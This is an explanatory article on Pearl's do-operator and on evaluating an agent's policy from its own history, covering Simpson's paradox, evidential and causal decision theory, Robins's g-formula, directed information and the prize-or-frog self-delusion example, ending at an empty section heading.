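# Evaluating a policy with Pearl's do-operator: when an agent's own past choices count as evidence

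## Seeing an action and setting it

The do-operator is a notation from causal inference, the study of what would happen to a system if someone changed part of it. It distinguishes finding that a variable has a certain value from making it take that value. Ordinary probability theory writes both in the same way. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, a paper from 1994, explains the difference with a barometer. A low reading is evidence of a coming storm, but a person who forces the needle down to the same reading learns nothing about the weather. The usual rule for updating probabilities would treat the two cases alike, because both are expressed as "the barometer reads x."

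An agent's actions can resemble either case, and a single act can be both a means and a piece of evidence. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) give the example of looking at cat pictures online, which is a way of putting off work and may also be a sign that the air in the room is bad. Decision theorists use the do-operator to state when an agent should draw conclusions from its own conduct. They disagree about which actions the operator applies to, and this changes how good a given plan appears.

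### Policies, histories and hidden states

An agent takes an action, receives an observation, takes another action, and so on. Its history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. A policy, usually written π, is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action, from what the agent remembers. A hidden state, s, is a fact that the agent does not observe and that may influence its observations, its actions or both. The air quality in the room is an example.

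A utility function u assigns each observation e a number for how good it is for the agent. The expected utility of a policy is the average of these numbers, each weighted by the probability of its observation if the agent follows the policy. On every position in the debate, the agent should maximise an average of this kind, and the positions differ only in the probabilities used as weights.

### The causal graph and the deleted factor

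A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. No chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. The variables with arrows into x are the parents of x. Each variable contributes one factor, the probability of its value given the values of its parents, and the product of these factors is the joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of values:

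P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Any joint distribution can be written as such a product. Calling the graph causal adds the assumption that each factor describes a separate mechanism, which would keep working as before if somebody interfered with the others. Most of the assumptions are in the missing arrows. As Pearl (2009) emphasises in *Causal inference in statistics*, a missing arrow means there is no influence, whereas an arrow only allows for one of unspecified strength.

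For a single decision, Everitt and colleagues use a graph with three nodes. The hidden state s influences both the action a and the observation e, and the action also influences the observation:

P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a)

Here s is a confounder, a common cause of an action and an outcome. The middle factor, P(a | s), describes how the action ordinarily comes about.

The intervention do(a) deletes that middle factor and inserts the chosen value a wherever the action appears in the others:

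P(s, e | do(a)) = P(s) × P(e | s, a)

Setting the action a removes the arrow from s to a in the graph. In general, we strike out the factor of every variable that is set and keep the rest. This rule is called truncated factorisation, and also the g-formula or the manipulation theorem, because several groups arrived at it in the 1980s and early 1990s.

The intervention do(π) replaces the deleted factor, P(a | s), with the probability that π gives the action. When there is only one action to take, the value of π is the average of the values of do(a), weighted by π's probabilities. Studying do(a) is therefore enough in that case, but plans with several actions need more care.

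The rule assumes that the intervention changes only one mechanism. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016), a chapter of an introductory textbook, gives the example of a drug that might work differently on people who have to take it against their religious convictions. The model needs to represent such an effect separately.

### A doctor who sees severity

Half of a doctor's patients have a severe form of a disease and half have a mild form. The doctor can tell which is which, and treats 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Mild patients recover with probability 0.9 if treated and 0.8 if not, and severe patients with probability 0.6 if treated and 0.3 if not. A hospital manager has to decide whether to treat every patient. The manager knows all these numbers but cannot tell a severe patient from a mild one, so severity is the hidden state. Among 1,000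 patients, the expected numbers are as follows.

| Severity | Treatment | Patients | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Treated | 450 | 270 | 0.6 |
| Severe | Untreated | 50 | 15 | 0.3 |
| Mild | Treated | 50 | 45 | 0.9 |
| Mild | Untreated | 450 | 360 | 0.8 |

Suppose the manager conditions on treatment. Of the 500 treated patients, 315 recover (0.63), compared with 375 of the 500 untreated patients (0.75). Both numbers are correct as predictions. Someone who draws a file at random and learns that the patient was treated should put the chance of recovery at 0.63. But the numbers are a poor guide to what the manager should do. Severe cases make up 90% of the treated patients and only 10% of the untreated ones, so the comparison mixes the effect of the treatment with the doctor's reasons for giving it.

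Now suppose the manager intervenes and has everybody treated. The doctor's habit no longer determines who gets the treatment, so the factor P(a | s) drops out, and half of the patients are still severe. Of the 500 severe patients, 300 recover, as do 450 of the 500 mild ones, which makes 750 in 1,000, or 0.75. If nobody gets the treatment, 150 severe patients and 400 mild ones recover, or 0.55 overall. Treatment therefore raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points, the average of its benefit to mild patients (10 points) and to severe ones (30 points), even though it looked worse by 12 points under the doctor's practice. Treating everyone also beats that practice, under which 690 patients in 1,000 recover.

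This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and it can also occur with less tidy figures. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell work through a table of 700 patients in which gender takes the place of severity. They calculate a recovery rate of about 0.83 if everyone is given the drug and 0.78 if no one is, although the pooled figures suggest that the drug does harm.

The manager's calculation contains a general formula. Write Pₘ for the probabilities in the altered model, where the arrow from s to a is gone. By definition P(e | do(a)) is Pₘ(e | a), and splitting this by severity gives

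Pₘ(e | a) = Σₛ Pₘ(s | a) × Pₘ(e | s, a)

where Σₛ means a sum over the values of s. In the altered model nothing connects severity with treatment except the effect of both on recovery, so Pₘ(s | a) equals Pₘ(s). The manager's decision does not change how many patients are severe, so Pₘ(s) equals the original P(s). Nor does it change how a patient of given severity responds, so Pₘ(e | s, a) equals the original P(e | s, a). The result is the adjustment formula:

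P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(s) × P(e | s, a)

Conditioning, on the other hand, gives

P(e | a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × P(e | s, a)

The two expressions differ only in the weights they give to severe and mild cases. For treated patients, the adjustment formula weights each at 0.5, while conditioning weights severe cases at 0.9 and mild cases at 0.1.

An equivalent calculation shows where the difference arises. Severe patients who are treated and recover make up 0.27 of all patients, and mild ones make up 0.045. Conditioning on treatment divides both numbers by the overall share of treated patients, 0.5, which gives 0.54 + 0.09 = 0.63. Intervening divides each number by the probability of treatment at that level of severity, 0.9 for severe patients and 0.1 for mild ones, which gives 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75. Dividing by 0.1 counts each treated mild patient ten times, because only one in ten mild patients is treated.

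Seeing and setting therefore agree whenever the action has the same probability in every hidden state. If the doctor tossed a coin for each patient, P(a | s) would be 0.5 in every state and the two divisions would match. Randomised trials rely on this. Seeing and setting also agree for anyone who knows s. Among severe patients, the recovery rate under treatment is 0.6 whether the doctor chose the treatment or the manager imposed it. Pearl proves more generally that once the parents of a variable are known, it makes no difference whether its value came from an intervention.

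### Why the probabilities alone are not enough

Everything in the table can be computed from the joint distribution of severity, treatment and recovery. The intervention cannot, because the same distribution fits more than one causal story. Imagine that the doctor does toss a coin, and that the treatment itself drives the disease into its severe form in 90% of patients, while only 10% of the untreated end up severe. The arrow now runs from treatment to severity, and the product is

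P(s, a, e) = P(a) × P(s | a) × P(e | s, a)

All four rows of the table are unchanged. But the action has no parents in this graph, so its factor is P(a), and deleting it leaves P(s | a) × P(e | s, a). Intervening gives the same results as conditioning, 0.63 with treatment and 0.75 without it, so the manager should withhold the treatment. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell describe a realistic counterpart in which a drug acts partly through blood pressure, and researchers measure blood pressure at the end of the study. Researchers who adjusted for it as though it were a prior difference between patients would misestimate the drug's effect.

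Pearl concludes from cases like this that a distribution does not determine how it would change if external conditions changed, so every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test. He applies this point to confounders, which many researchers have tried to define as variables associated with both the treatment and the outcome. Severity meets that definition in both stories about the doctor, but it confounds the comparison only in the story where it influences who gets treated.

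An agent reasoning about its own history has one advantage over the manager because it knows the order in which things happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) reports Pearl's theorem that time order, together with some further conditions, is enough to recover the graph from the distribution. One of those conditions is that no common cause is missing from the list of variables. A hidden state that influences both the agent's actions and its observations violates this condition, so the agent has to supply its own causal assumption.

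Researchers disagree about how much of this lies outside probability theory. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe the field as the science of the consequences of interventions and hold that it needs assumptions beyond the ordinary statistical ones. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues the opposite, tracing Pearl's rules for do to the laws of probability, the definition of a Bayesian network (a graph with a factor for each node) and the definition of an intervention on such a network. Pearl's 1994 paper partly accommodates this view. It adds to the graph an extra parent of the action, a variable that is either "idle" or set to do(a), so that an intervention becomes ordinary conditioning on that variable. In the original three-variable model do(a) is not an event, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds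 the notation P(e | do(a)) misleading. The dispute matters less here than it might appear to, because on either account someone has to specify the direction of the arrows before anything can be computed.

### Two rules for choosing an action

The manager was not part of the mechanism that produced the doctor's choices. The problem is harder when an agent's own choice depends on the hidden state. Suppose the doctor cannot consciously tell how ill a patient is, but something in the patient's appearance sways her, so she still treats 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. She knows this about herself and is now deciding whether to treat a new patient.

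Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells it to choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. In the formulation of Everitt and colleagues, which uses the do-operator for CDT, the values of an act a are

EDT: Σₑ u(e) × Σₛ P(s | a) × P(e | s, a)

CDT: Σₑ u(e) × Σₛ P(s) × P(e | s, a)

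The formulas differ only in that EDT uses P(s | a), the probability of the hidden state given the act, while CDT uses P(s), the state's probability without conditioning on the act. If recovery has utility 1 and anything else 0, the expected utilities are the recovery probabilities already computed. Under EDT, treating is worth 0.63 and not treating 0.75, so the doctor leaves the patient untreated. Under CDT, treating is worth 0.75 and not treating 0.55, so she treats.

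A defender of CDT's formula can say that an act under one's direct control should not change one's beliefs about things the act does not affect, and the doctor's decision does not make the patient more or less ill. A defender of EDT's formula can reply that if she is nine times as likely to treat a severe patient as a mild one, then her treating this patient is evidence about how ill the patient is, whatever the direction of causation. The reply is hard to fault as a point about evidence, and an onlooker who knew her habits would use it. The defender of CDT disputes only that she should use it while she is still deciding.

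The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which the act has no effect on the bad outcome. Cheryl has an occasional potassium deficiency, with probability 0.2 on a given day, which she cannot detect. The deficiency raises the probability that she eats a banana from 0.1 to 0.9, and the probability that she gets a migraine from 0.1 to 0.9. A banana gives her 1 unit of utility and a migraine takes away 20. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 conditional on eating a banana and about 0.12 conditional on abstaining, so under EDT the expected utilities are roughly −12 and −2.4, and she abstains. Under an intervention, the probability of a migraine is 0.26 either way. The expected utilities under CDT are therefore −4.2 for eating the banana and −5.2 for abstaining, and the difference is the 1 unit of utility from the banana.

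Many people think that Cheryl should eat the banana. Opinion is more divided on Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has filled a box based on a forecast of the agent's choice. The two formulas give opposite answers here too. A more basic question is whether a deliberate choice is an intervention, as the CDT formula assumes.

### An action already taken

Both rules deal with an act that the agent has yet to perform. Suppose the doctor with the unnoticed hunch treats a patient in the morning and must decide in the afternoon whether to transfer the patient to intensive care, which only severe patients need. She remembers giving the treatment. If she conditions on it, the probability that the patient is severe is 0.9, since she treats nine severe patients for every mild one. If she enters it as an intervention, the probability is 0.5. If she then learns that the patient has not recovered, the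 probabilities rise to 0.97 and 0.80. The second also rises because an intervention blocks inferences from the act to its causes, but not inferences from later observations. The difference is now smaller, but it could still affect whether she should transfer the patient.

The definition of do(a) does not settle which figure she should use. Pearl derived the deletion rule for a distribution that represents general knowledge, before any specific observation, but an agent partway through a history has already made observations. A common interpretation of the operator does not settle the question either. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) associates seeing with watching another agent act, and setting with the results of one's own actions. A remembered action is the agent's own, but it is also a recorded fact, much like another agent's action.

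The order of the steps also matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one evaluates an intervention by first altering the model and then conditioning on what happens in the altered world. For a counterfactual question, about what would have happened had things gone differently, one conditions first and then alters the model. An agent that acts, observes and acts again needs both orders. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) notes that probabilities for such sequences, with one intervention before the observation and another after it, make perfect sense in Pearl's framework but that Pearl does not discuss them. It also mentions that a reader of Pearl's book complained of having no notation to distinguish an observation made before an intervention from one made after it.

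For each action in a history, the joint distribution includes a factor, the probability of that action given whatever influenced it. EDT and CDT each have a rule for handling the factor of the action now under consideration. Once an action is in the past and the agent remembers it, should later calculations keep its factor, which treats the action as a condition, or remove it, which treats the action as an intervention?

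## Intervening on the whole plan

One answer is to replace the factor for every action, past or future, with the policy under evaluation. The idea comes from epidemiology, where James Robins published a method in 1986 for studying mortality among workers exposed to a hazard for years. Workers who fall ill tend to leave their jobs, so the people with the longest exposure are often the healthiest, and the hazard can look harmless. Exposure at each stage depends on health so far, which depends on earlier exposure. The same loop arises for any agent that chooses actions based on observations its earlier actions affected.

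In their 1995 paper *Probabilistic evaluation of sequential plans from causal models with hidden variables*, Pearl and Robins (2013) restated the problem in terms of causal graphs and the do-operator. They describe the task as evaluating a new plan by watching other planners, who do not disclose everything that prompted their decisions. An agent considering a change of policy has much the same task, since it has a record of acting under one rule and wants to know how well another would do.

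This literature calls a policy a plan, a strategy or a regime. A fixed plan settles every action in advance, such as "treat today and again in a month". A responsive plan lets later actions depend on what happens in between, such as "treat again in a month only if a symptom appears". In *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment strategies*, Dawid and Didelez (2010) give the example of anticoagulants after a stroke, where doctors adjust the dose whenever a measure of blood clotting leaves its target range. They expect fixed plans to be of little practical interest, because the best action usually depends on what has happened so far. Peña's lecture slides, *Causal Inference with Graphical Models*, add plans that choose each action at random, with probabilities that depend on the history. All of these plans are policies in the sense of π.

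### Replacing the rule

Suppose an agent takes the actions a₁, …, aₙ and receives an observation eₜ after each action aₜ. Write hₜ for the history just before action aₜ. Under the rule that produced the records, the joint distribution is

P(s, a₁, e₁, …, aₙ, eₙ) = P(s) × ∏ₜ P(aₜ | s, hₜ) × ∏ₜ P(eₜ | s, hₜ, aₜ)

where ∏ₜ means a product over all stages. The intervention do(π) strikes out every factor P(aₜ | s, hₜ) and inserts π(aₜ | hₜ), the probability that the policy gives the action after that history. The value of the policy is then

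V(π) = Σ u(e₁, …, eₙ) × P(s) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) × ∏ₜ P(eₜ | s, hₜ, aₜ)

with the sum running over all hidden states and all histories. The hidden state does not appear in π(aₜ | hₜ), because a policy can respond only to what the agent remembers. If the hidden state changes over time, each change has a factor of its own, and those factors stay in place as well. For a fixed plan, π(aₜ | hₜ) is 1 for the prescribed action and 0 for any other, so V(π) reduces to the expected utility under do(a₁, …, aₙ).

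The factors P(aₜ | s, hₜ) are replaced because they describe how actions were chosen under the old rule. An evaluation that kept them would predict the results of π from behavior that the agent abandons when it follows π. The other factors stay because they describe how the hidden state arises and how the world responds to each action, and changing the policy affects neither. An experiment could also check the answer. If a hospital assigned π to a large group of new patients, their average utility would approach V(π).

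As with a single action, the argument assumes that the intervention changes no other mechanism. The intervention also leaves P(s) unchanged, so adopting π does not count as evidence about the hidden state, though a defender of EDT may dispute this.

### Two treatments and a symptom

A hypothetical hospital treats patients in two stages. A coin toss decides who gets the first treatment. After that stage, the disease is severe with probability 0.25 in patients who had the first treatment and 0.5 in those who didn't. Nobody records severity, but the staff do record a symptom that appears in 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Doctors then give the second treatment to 90% of patients with the symptom and 10% of those without it. Recovery depends on severity and the second treatment, with the same probabilities as in the earlier example. Mild patients recover with probability 0.9 if they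 get the second treatment and 0.8 if they don't. For severe patients, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3.

Write a₁ and a₂ for the two treatments, s for severity, e₁ for the symptom and e₂ for recovery. The joint distribution is

P(a₁, s, e₁, a₂, e₂) = P(a₁) × P(s | a₁) × P(e₁ | s) × P(a₂ | e₁) × P(e₂ | s, a₂)

To evaluate a plan, we remove P(a₁) and P(a₂ | e₁), which describe the coin toss and the doctors' habit. The fixed plan (0, 1) withholds the first treatment and gives everyone the second. Half of the patients become severe and recover with probability 0.6, and the other half recover with probability 0.9, so the plan's value is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. Under the plan (1, 1), only a quarter become severe, so the value is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.825. The table compares these values with the recovery rates among patients in the records who happened to receive the same treatments.

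| Plan (first, second treatment) | Value under do(π) | Recovery rate in the records |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.55 | 0.670 |
| (0, 1) | 0.75 | 0.678 |
| (1, 0) | 0.675 | 0.748 |
| (1, 1) | 0.825 | 0.754 |

Conditioning on the records nearly hides the benefit of the second treatment. Among patients without the first treatment, the second raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points, but the recorded recovery rates with and without it differ by less than one point. Doctors give the second treatment in response to the symptom, which is a sign of severity, so 74% of the patients who got it were severe cases, compared with 26% of those who did not. The recorded rates would also lead a hospital that could afford only one of the two treatments to choose the first, though the second does more good.

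### Holding the symptom fixed

An obvious fix is to compare only patients who match on the symptom. The next table gives the recorded recovery rate for each combination of first treatment and symptom.

| First treatment | Symptom | Share of patients with that first treatment | Recovery with second treatment | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| No | No | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
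| Yes | Yes | 0.35 | 0.729 | 0.514 |
| Yes | No | 0.65 | 0.877 | 0.762 |

For patients without the first treatment, the second treatment now shows a benefit of 26 points if they have the symptom and 14 if they do not, which averages to the correct 20.

But the same comparison understates the effect of the first treatment. When everyone goes on to receive the second treatment, the first raises recovery from 0.75 to 0.825, or 7.5 points. The difference is only 6.9 points among patients with the symptom and 3.7 among those without it. Weighting these figures by how common the symptom is among all patients gives an average of 5.0 points, a third too low. The first treatment works by making severe disease less common, and patients who share the same symptom already resemble each other in severity, so holding the symptom fixed removes part of the effect. Pearl and Robins, citing the statistician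 David Cox, call adjustment for variables affected by the treatment "one of the deadliest sins in the design of statistical experiments".

So an analyst who ignores the symptom misjudges the second treatment, and one who holds it fixed misjudges the first. Robins's g-formula avoids both errors by using the symptom in two different ways:

P(e₂ | do(a₁, a₂)) = Σ P(e₁ | a₁) × P(e₂ | a₁, e₁, a₂)

where the sum runs over the two values of e₁. The last factor compares patients who have the same symptom, which takes care of the doctors' habit. The factor P(e₁ | a₁) then weights the symptom by how often it occurs after the first treatment in question, so that any reduction in severity counts in that treatment's favour. For the plan (1, 1) this gives 0.35 × 0.729 + 0.65 × 0.877 = 0.825, and for (0, 1) it gives 0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.75. Both match the values computed from severity, although severity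 appears nowhere in the formula. As Dawid and Didelez point out, Robins contrasted his method with conventional regression, which can give biased answers even when the records contain everything that is needed.

### Plans that respond to what happens

The plan "no first treatment, then treat only if the symptom appears" has a value of 0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.68. It gives the second treatment to half of the patients. If a hospital chose that half at random, the value would be only 0.65, the average of 0.75 and 0.55. With a single action, the value of a policy is an average of the values of do(a), but the value of a responsive plan is not in general an average of the values of fixed plans chosen without looking at the patient. Here, the second treatment depends on the symptom, which carries information about severity, and the benefit of that treatment also depends on severity.

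One can also apply the formula to the doctors' existing habit as though it were a new policy. For patients without the first treatment, the result is 0.674, which equals the share of those patients who recover in the records, as it should when a rule is replaced with itself.

Dawid and Didelez do the calculation recursively, working backwards from the outcome. The recursion starts with the utility of each complete history. It then averages over the possible values of each observation and over the actions that π might choose at each decision. Choosing the best action at each decision, instead of averaging over actions, turns the recursion into dynamic programming, the standard method for finding an optimal sequence of decisions.

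In the hospital example the second treatment helps everybody, so the best plan is (1, 1). But suppose its side effects reduce utility by 0.15, where a recovery is worth 1. For a patient who had the first treatment and now shows the symptom, giving the second is worth 0.729 − 0.15 = 0.579, compared with 0.514 for withholding it. For a patient without the symptom, giving it is worth 0.727, compared with 0.762 for withholding it. After the first treatment, it is therefore best to give the second only if the symptom appears. This plan is worth about 0.698, while either fixed plan that includes the first treatment is worth 0.675 and no plan without it exceeds 0.605. The agent can follow this plan only if it still remembers the symptom at the second stage. Policies for agents with less complete memories raise further problems.

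### The sequential back-door condition

An agent that knows every factor in its causal model, including those for the hidden state, can compute V(π) directly. More often it has only the frequencies of the recorded variables, and it needs some reason to think that they are enough. Pearl and Robins give a condition that one can check on the graph. For each action aₖ there must be a set Zₖ, possibly empty, of recorded variables that satisfies two requirements:

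- No member of Zₖ lies downstream of aₖ or of any later action.
- Given the earlier actions and the sets Z₁, …, Zₖ, the outcome is independent of aₖ in a graph from which one has deleted the arrows out of aₖ and the arrows into all later actions.

Each deletion has a purpose. With the arrows out of aₖ gone, the action has no effects, so any remaining association between it and the outcome must come from a common cause or something similar. Deleting the arrows into later actions reflects the fact that the plan will set those actions. When the condition holds, the effect of a fixed plan on an outcome e is

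P(e | do(a₁, …, aₙ)) = Σ P(e | z₁, …, zₙ, a₁, …, aₙ) × ∏ₖ P(zₖ | z₁, …, zₖ₋₁, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all values of the variables in the sets.

In the hospital example, Z₁ can be empty because a coin toss decided the first treatment and nothing else links it to recovery once its outgoing arrow is removed. The second treatment is still connected to recovery by a path that runs back through the symptom to severity, then forward to recovery. Conditioning on the symptom blocks this path, so Z₂ contains the symptom. Z₁ can't contain the symptom, because it is downstream of the first treatment. With these choices, the general formula becomes the one used above.

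A careless choice of Z₁ can rule out every acceptable choice of Z₂. Pearl and Robins prove that this cannot happen if no set has superfluous members, which gives a step-by-step test for whether suitable sets exist. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so if a plan fails it, one may still be able to work out the plan's effect from the records by other means. It also assumes that the graph is correct, and in particular that the graph omits no arrow from a hidden variable to an action.

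Pearl and Robins illustrate the condition with AIDS patients who receive two doses of bactrim, a drug that prevents a form of pneumonia and may also prolong life in other ways. Doctors based the first dose partly on the patient's history of pneumonia, which the data omit. They based the second on the first dose and on whether pneumonia had occurred since. The patient's immune status, also unrecorded, influences both pneumonia and survival. The condition still holds when Z₂ includes whether pneumonia occurred between the doses, so the effect of any two predetermined doses can be calculated from the records.

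Dawid and Didelez show that on this graph the method works only for fixed plans, in which the second dose does not depend on whether the patient develops pneumonia. The unrecorded history influenced both the first dose and the risk of pneumonia, so the rate of pneumonia among patients on a given dose is not the rate that the dose would produce. For a fixed plan this distortion cancels out, because neither the history nor pneumonia affects survival given the doses and immune status. The outcome of a responsive plan depends on how often pneumonia occurs, so the distortion remains. *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012) later offered a more general method for responsive plans, built on existing algorithms for identifying causal effects.

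### The stability condition

Dawid and Didelez prefer an assumption they call stability, which can be stated without graphs or hidden variables. It holds if each observation, given the recorded history and the latest action, has the same probability under the old rule and the new policy. In the hospital example, 66% of patients who have the symptom and receive only the second treatment recover. Stability implies that this figure would still be 66% if the hospital gave the second treatment to everyone.

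If stability holds, the hidden state drops out of the formula for the value of a policy:

V(π) = Σ u(e₁, …, eₙ) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) × ∏ₜ P(eₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

The agent chooses π and can estimate everything else from the records, so it can evaluate every responsive plan that uses the recorded information. The assumption therefore allows more than the sequential back-door condition, which covers fixed plans, but it is also stricter. The AIDS example violates it, even though the effects of fixed plans can still be worked out in that example.

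The records must also contain examples of what the policy would do. Any action that π might take after some history must have had a chance of occurring after that history under the old rule, a requirement Dawid and Didelez call positivity. If doctors had never given the second treatment to patients without the symptom, we could not learn from the records what happens when everyone receives it.

Stability is a relation between two regimes, so data from only one of them cannot establish it. Dawid and Didelez give the example of a study that selects pupils for extra tutoring at home. The procedures and expectations for the family would differ depending on whether the study selected the pupil, the pupil asked for the tutoring, or the parents did. The pupils' later results might then depend on how the tutoring came about, as well as on whether they had it. An agent that changes its own policy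 may face a similar problem if people around it respond to the change itself.

Stability more familiarly fails because of a hidden confounder. Suppose the doctors at the second stage can see how severe the disease is, and treat 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones, whatever the symptom. In the records, only 61% of patients who had the symptom and received only the second treatment now recover, because nearly all of them are severe. The figure would still be 66% if the hospital treated everyone at the second stage. Applying the g-formula to these records gives 0.65 for the plan (0, 1) and 0.72 for (0, 0), which makes the second treatment look harmful. The values under do(π) remain 0.75 and 0.55, since only the doctors' habit has changed. Adjusting for the symptom does not fully remove the confounding, because the symptom is an imperfect indicator of severity.

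Even with hidden variables, one can argue for stability by first assuming that the world's mechanisms, including hidden ones, work the same way under both regimes. Dawid and Didelez describe two further assumptions, either of which is then enough, given a suitable version of positivity. One is that the old rule depended only on recorded information, as when the doctors based their choices on the symptom. The other is that the hidden variables, even if they influenced the actions, make no difference to later observations given the recorded history. For an agent examining its own past, the first of these two assumptions is a claim about what its actions were based on.

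### Conditioning in the order of time

Information theorists reached a similar formula from the study of communication. When a sender can see what has arrived at the other end, later signals depend on earlier outputs, much as an agent's later actions depend on earlier observations. James Massey introduced a measure for such exchanges, called directed information, in 1990, building on earlier work by Hans Marko. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, set out the theory together with the related idea of causal conditioning, which comes from Gerhard Kramer. With actions as inputs and observations as outputs, the causally conditioned probability is

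P(e₁, …, eₙ ‖ a₁, …, aₙ) = ∏ₜ P(eₜ | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁, a₁, …, aₜ)

The double bar means that each observation is conditioned only on earlier observations and the actions taken up to that time. Ordinary conditioning on the whole action sequence would also use the later actions, aₜ₊₁, …, aₙ.

The difference between ordinary and causal conditioning matters whenever actions respond to observations. Suppose an agent watches a fair coin land and then calls out the result. If the agent calls heads, the coin must have landed heads, so the ordinary conditional probability of heads given that call is 1. If heads is worth 1 and tails 0, conditioning on the call makes "always call heads" look like a plan with a guaranteed payoff. The right figure for evaluating the plan is the causally conditioned probability of heads, which is 0.5 because the call comes after the toss and so isn't treated as evidence about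 it.

Directed information measures how much is flowing each way. The mutual information between two variables is the average reduction in uncertainty about one on learning the other, measured here in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The directed information from actions to observations is

I(a → e) = Σₜ I(a₁, …, aₜ ; eₜ | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁)

Each term measures how much the actions so far add to a prediction of the next observation, beyond what earlier observations provide. Massey proved that the mutual information between the two sequences equals the sum of these terms plus a second quantity that runs from earlier observations to later actions. Tsur and colleagues give an example in which one sequence is a series of fair coin tosses and each symbol of the other copies the previous toss. For n symbols, n − 1 bits run from the original to the copy and none run back. The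 mutual information is also n − 1 bits, but it doesn't show which sequence is the original.

The part that runs from observations to actions also equals the average discrepancy between ordinary and causal conditioning, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. This discrepancy is one bit in the coin example. It is about 0.53 bits for the hospital's patients without the first treatment when doctors base treatment on the symptom, because learning whether a patient got the second treatment removes just over half of the uncertainty about the symptom. It would be zero if actions did not depend on any observations.

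The joint probability of actions and observations splits into two products. The first has a factor for each action given the history before it, and the second is the causally conditioned probability of the observations. Replacing the first product with ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) gives the formula for V(π) under stability. Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, shows that the causally conditioned probability coincides with Pearl's intervention in a system where every variable depends only on earlier variables in the model and on its own independent source of noise. He also notes that Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter had independently constructed the same object to study channels with feedback.

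The match fails when a hidden state influences both actions and observations. With one action and one observation, there are no later actions to leave out, so P(e ‖ a) equals P(e | a). Causal conditioning therefore makes the treatment look harmful in the earlier single-stage example, just as ordinary conditioning does. *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) makes the related point that results from this whole family of measures are always relative to the set of variables observed.

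Conditioning only on earlier events prevents later actions from serving as evidence about earlier observations, but an action can still be evidence about a hidden state s that influenced it. We can correct for this by including s in the sequence at the point where it arises, removing the factors for the actions, and only then summing over s. If we sum over s first, P(eₜ | hₜ, aₜ) depends on the old rule for choosing actions, and inserting π afterwards does not remove that dependence.

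## Treating one's own past actions as interventions

An agent partway through a history can also use the do-operator to work out what to believe about the hidden state, without evaluating a new policy. It drops the factors for the actions it has already taken and keeps the factors for its observations. It then learns from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them.

Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, treated an agent's own past actions as interventions while trying to build a controller for an unknown environment out of controllers designed for known ones. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, applied the same approach to agents that imitate an expert. They call it self-delusion when an agent instead infers facts about the world from an action it generated without access to those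 facts.

### The prize-or-frog problem

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. Here s is the box with the prize, a is the box that is opened and e is what is inside the opened box. A model of the expert's behaviour has three factors. P(s) is 0.5 for each box. P(a | s) is 1 if a = s and 0 otherwise. Under P(e | s, a), e is certain to be the prize if a = s and the frog otherwise.

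Someone who watches the expert without knowing s can use this model by conditioning on the expert's action. Before the expert acts, the watcher assigns each box a 0.5 probability of being opened. Once the expert opens box 1, the watcher can infer that the prize is in box 1, and this inference is always correct.

Now let an imitator take the expert's place. It does not know s, so the model tells it to choose each box with probability 0.5. Suppose it picks box 1. If it conditions on its pick, it gets

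P(s = 1 | a = 1) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

and is certain of winning before it has looked inside. It would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2. If it enters the pick as an intervention, the factor P(a | s) drops out:

P(s = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(s = 1) = 0.5

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The second figure is right, since an imitator who picks at random wins half the time.

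The mistake does no harm if the imitator only has to choose between the boxes, because conditioning makes both look equally good. But suppose the prize has a utility of 1, the frog has a utility of 0, and after picking a box the imitator can exchange it unopened for a certain utility of 0.8. An imitator that conditions on its choice values its box at 1, so it refuses the exchange and receives 0.5 on average. An imitator that treats its choice as an intervention values the box at 0.5, so it accepts.

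An imitator that conditions on its own past choice also can't learn from a loss. It assigns the frog a probability of zero, so when the frog appears, the formula for updating beliefs divides zero by zero. An imitator that treats its choice as an intervention can conclude from the frog that the prize is in the other box.

The model accurately describes the expert, but the imitator copies the expert's actions without having the expert's reason for them. It chose by something like a coin toss, so its probability of picking each box is the same wherever the prize is. As Ortega and colleagues explain, the intervention replaces the expert's factor P(a | s) with one that does not depend on s. The new factor cancels from the calculation, so the pick is no longer evidence of where the prize is.

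### The Bayesian control rule

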